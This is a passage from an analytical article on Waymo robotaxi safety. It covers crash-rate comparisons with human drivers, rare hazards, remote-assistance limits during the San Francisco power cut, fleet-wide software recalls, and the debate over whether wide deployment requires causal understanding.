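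The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides a more independent check. It estimates a reduction in crashes of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's own estimates of 71% and 65% for injury crashes. But in San Francisco the institute found a 35% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%. The two may not have counted the same crashes. The human baseline may also explain part of the gap. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, but its estimate of the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

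The comparison with human drivers has two limits that matter for unfamiliar situations. It excludes freeways, where the construction incidents happened, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to judge deaths separately. US traffic kills roughly one person per 80 million miles driven, and at that rate only three or four deaths would be expected over this distance.

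Waymo announced the results as a counterfactual, stating that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. The 841 is a net figure, the expected 1,023 crashes minus the actual 182, counting one injured person per crash. Waymo could have prevented 841 crashes and caused none, if human drivers would also have had all 182, or prevented all 1,023 and caused 182 new ones, if human drivers would have had none of them. The crash rates are the same in both cases, and any crashes caused by mistakes peculiar to the software would be among the 182.

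### What an average can hide

A situation that a car meets once in ten million miles will have come up about 27 times in 271 million miles. Suppose that Waymo's cars injured someone every time. Those 27 crashes would be part of the 182. If engineers then fixed the problem completely, the total would fall to 155 and the reduction compared with human drivers would rise from 82% to 85%, so the overall record barely reflects how the cars handle this situation.

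Failures that injure no one do not affect the injury rate, so the closed-lane incidents of October and November would not have changed it even if they had happened on city streets.

A person has much less chance to practise. Waymo equates its mileage with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, at about 900,000 miles per lifetime. If a situation occurs once in ten million miles, only about one driver in eleven would ever meet it, and nearly all of them would have no earlier experience of it, so people have to rely on their general knowledge of the world. A company with a large fleet can collect 27 recordings of the situation and train its software on them.

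How much that helps depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. Suppose that a car meets something strange once in a million miles, and consider two possibilities:

| | 1,000 kinds of strange situation | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind comes up | Once in a billion miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Share of encounters that are new to the fleet after 271 million miles | 76% | 99.7% |
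| Share that are new after 3 billion miles | 5% | 97% |

If a kind of strange situation comes up on average once in N miles, the chance that the fleet hasn't met it after m miles is e^(−m/N). The fleet will eventually have seen nearly everything if almost all kinds come up much more often than once in 3 billion miles. But if most strange situations are of much rarer kinds, almost every one will still be new after 3 billion miles, and the software can handle it only by generalising from other situations. Waymo's crash rate so far could fit either possibility.

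Real situations have things in common, unlike the separate kinds in this example. Software that has learned to stop for unknown objects in the road doesn't need a recording of each object. The fewer kinds of response the software has to learn, the closer real driving is to the first column.

### Stopping and pulling over

Robotaxis also have ways of coping with situations that their software can't work out. The simplest is to stop, or to pull over and wait. On a quiet street, this avoids a difficult decision and causes only a minor nuisance.

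Stopping works less well as a fallback where it is itself dangerous. A stationary car in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and one in floodwater may be at greater risk than one that turned back. Even pulling over can be the wrong choice, since the Cruise car was doing this when it dragged the woman. To choose a safe place and moment to stop, the software needs some ability to predict what would happen if the car stopped there.

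### Remote help in a power cut

A Waymo car that meets a confusing situation can contact a person for help. Waymo says these staff give the car additional information about its surroundings. They can supply the causal knowledge that the software lacks, for example that a police officer is waving the car through because the street ahead is closed.

This help takes seconds at best, so it can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The software also has to detect when it needs help, so a car that fails to detect a ramp closure sign won't request help with it.

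The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed a further limit. It affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars detected the dark lights and were programmed to treat those junctions as four-way stops. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But in some cases the software sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

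The cars had to predict what would happen if they went now, which is an intervention question, and they could often do so without help. The main failure was having too few staff to handle a problem that affected the whole fleet at once.

A made-up example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. Twelve helpers can handle 1,440 requests an hour, which is enough. Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The helpers can still handle only 24 requests a minute, so each car gets help about once every 42 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for the other 37.

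More staff would shorten the wait, but a company would have to pay them on ordinary days too. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation, which reduces the need for help.

California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, and let officials order them to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes. Any car already inside the area must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car waiting for help at a dark junction may be unable to leave.

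### Keeping cars away from trouble

Waymo can also keep its cars from encountering a situation. It took them off flood-prone roads in April 2026 and stopped all driverless freeway trips in November, though it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

These restrictions depend on somebody knowing about the hazard beforehand. Waymo can put a planned ramp closure on its maps, and a weather forecast gives some warning of floods, but a traffic break may begin with no notice a few hundred metres ahead of the car. Wider restrictions will probably make the cars safer but the service less useful.

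### Updating the whole fleet

Human drivers mostly learn from their own mistakes, but when Waymo fixes a fault, every car gets the new software. Within two weeks, the June update had reached all the cars capable of driverless operation. It is therefore acceptable for a fleet to be worse than a person at handling something for the first time if it is much better from then on.

But somebody first has to notice the failure, and the update has to work. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all the affected cars had received the updated software. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under examination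 happened after Waymo had reported the remedy as installed.

School buses are familiar, and the rule for them is simple. The repeated violations therefore suggest trouble recognising the lights or weighing one rule against others, more than an inability to imagine a child running out from behind the bus. They also show that one update after a failure doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

Shared software also has a drawback, which is that many cars can make the same mistake. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars did so at a gap in a row of cones, where most human drivers would probably have made the right choice.

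### Does wide deployment require causal understanding?

Pearl and Mackenzie expect that programmers will have to add reactions to new situations one at a time unless cars have a model of causes. The recalls of 2025 and 2026 fit that expectation fairly well, since school buses, floods, closed lanes and hand signals each needed a separate remedy. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argued similarly in 2023 that the AI in cars can't understand a situation the way a person would, or account for factors it hasn't observed. On this view, a company can operate safely in a few well-studied cities, but each expansion will bring new surprises, and the company will need restrictions and remote staff to make up for the software's lack of understanding.

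Richens and Everitt's theorem gives this view some support, but only for an agent that performs well under a very wide range of changes. A robotaxi service just has to do well in the conditions where it operates and avoid serious harm elsewhere.

Waymo takes the opposite view. It argues that because its cars drive millions of miles a week, they regularly meet situations that an individual driver would find exceptional, such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing from behind a parked car. If the cars couldn't handle many of these, it reasons, their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers. It also cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled different strategies and found that introducing automated cars early would prevent more harm than waiting until they were much safer than people.

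Waymo's argument is sound for hazards common enough to affect the average. It proves little about hazards that come up once in ten million miles, because the average would be nearly the same if the cars failed every time. The RAND result concerns total harm, so it could justify deploying cars that handle rare events badly as long as they prevent enough ordinary crashes. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the cars can handle rare events.

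The two views also concern different kinds of deployment. A robotaxi company can close a road to its own cars, employ remote staff and suspend its service during a storm. A manufacturer that sells a driverless car for use on any road in any weather has fewer of these options. The owner may live where no one has mapped the roads in detail or where the phone signal is too weak for remote help. Coverage and fallbacks might be enough for the robotaxi in Phoenix but not for a car sold for use anywhere.

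The evidence so far favours Waymo's view for city streets, where its cars have driven a long way with few injuries, whether or not the software has anything Pearl would recognise as a causal model. There is no comparable record for freeways yet, and the first attempt at a fix did not prevent further incidents.

According to Potter, the California DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The department isn't asking Waymo to show that the cars understand causes. Engineers can test how the cars respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles by using staged closures and patrol cars. There is no complete list of other hazards, so the department will have to judge how well cars that handle known hazards will handle ones that nobody has thought to test.
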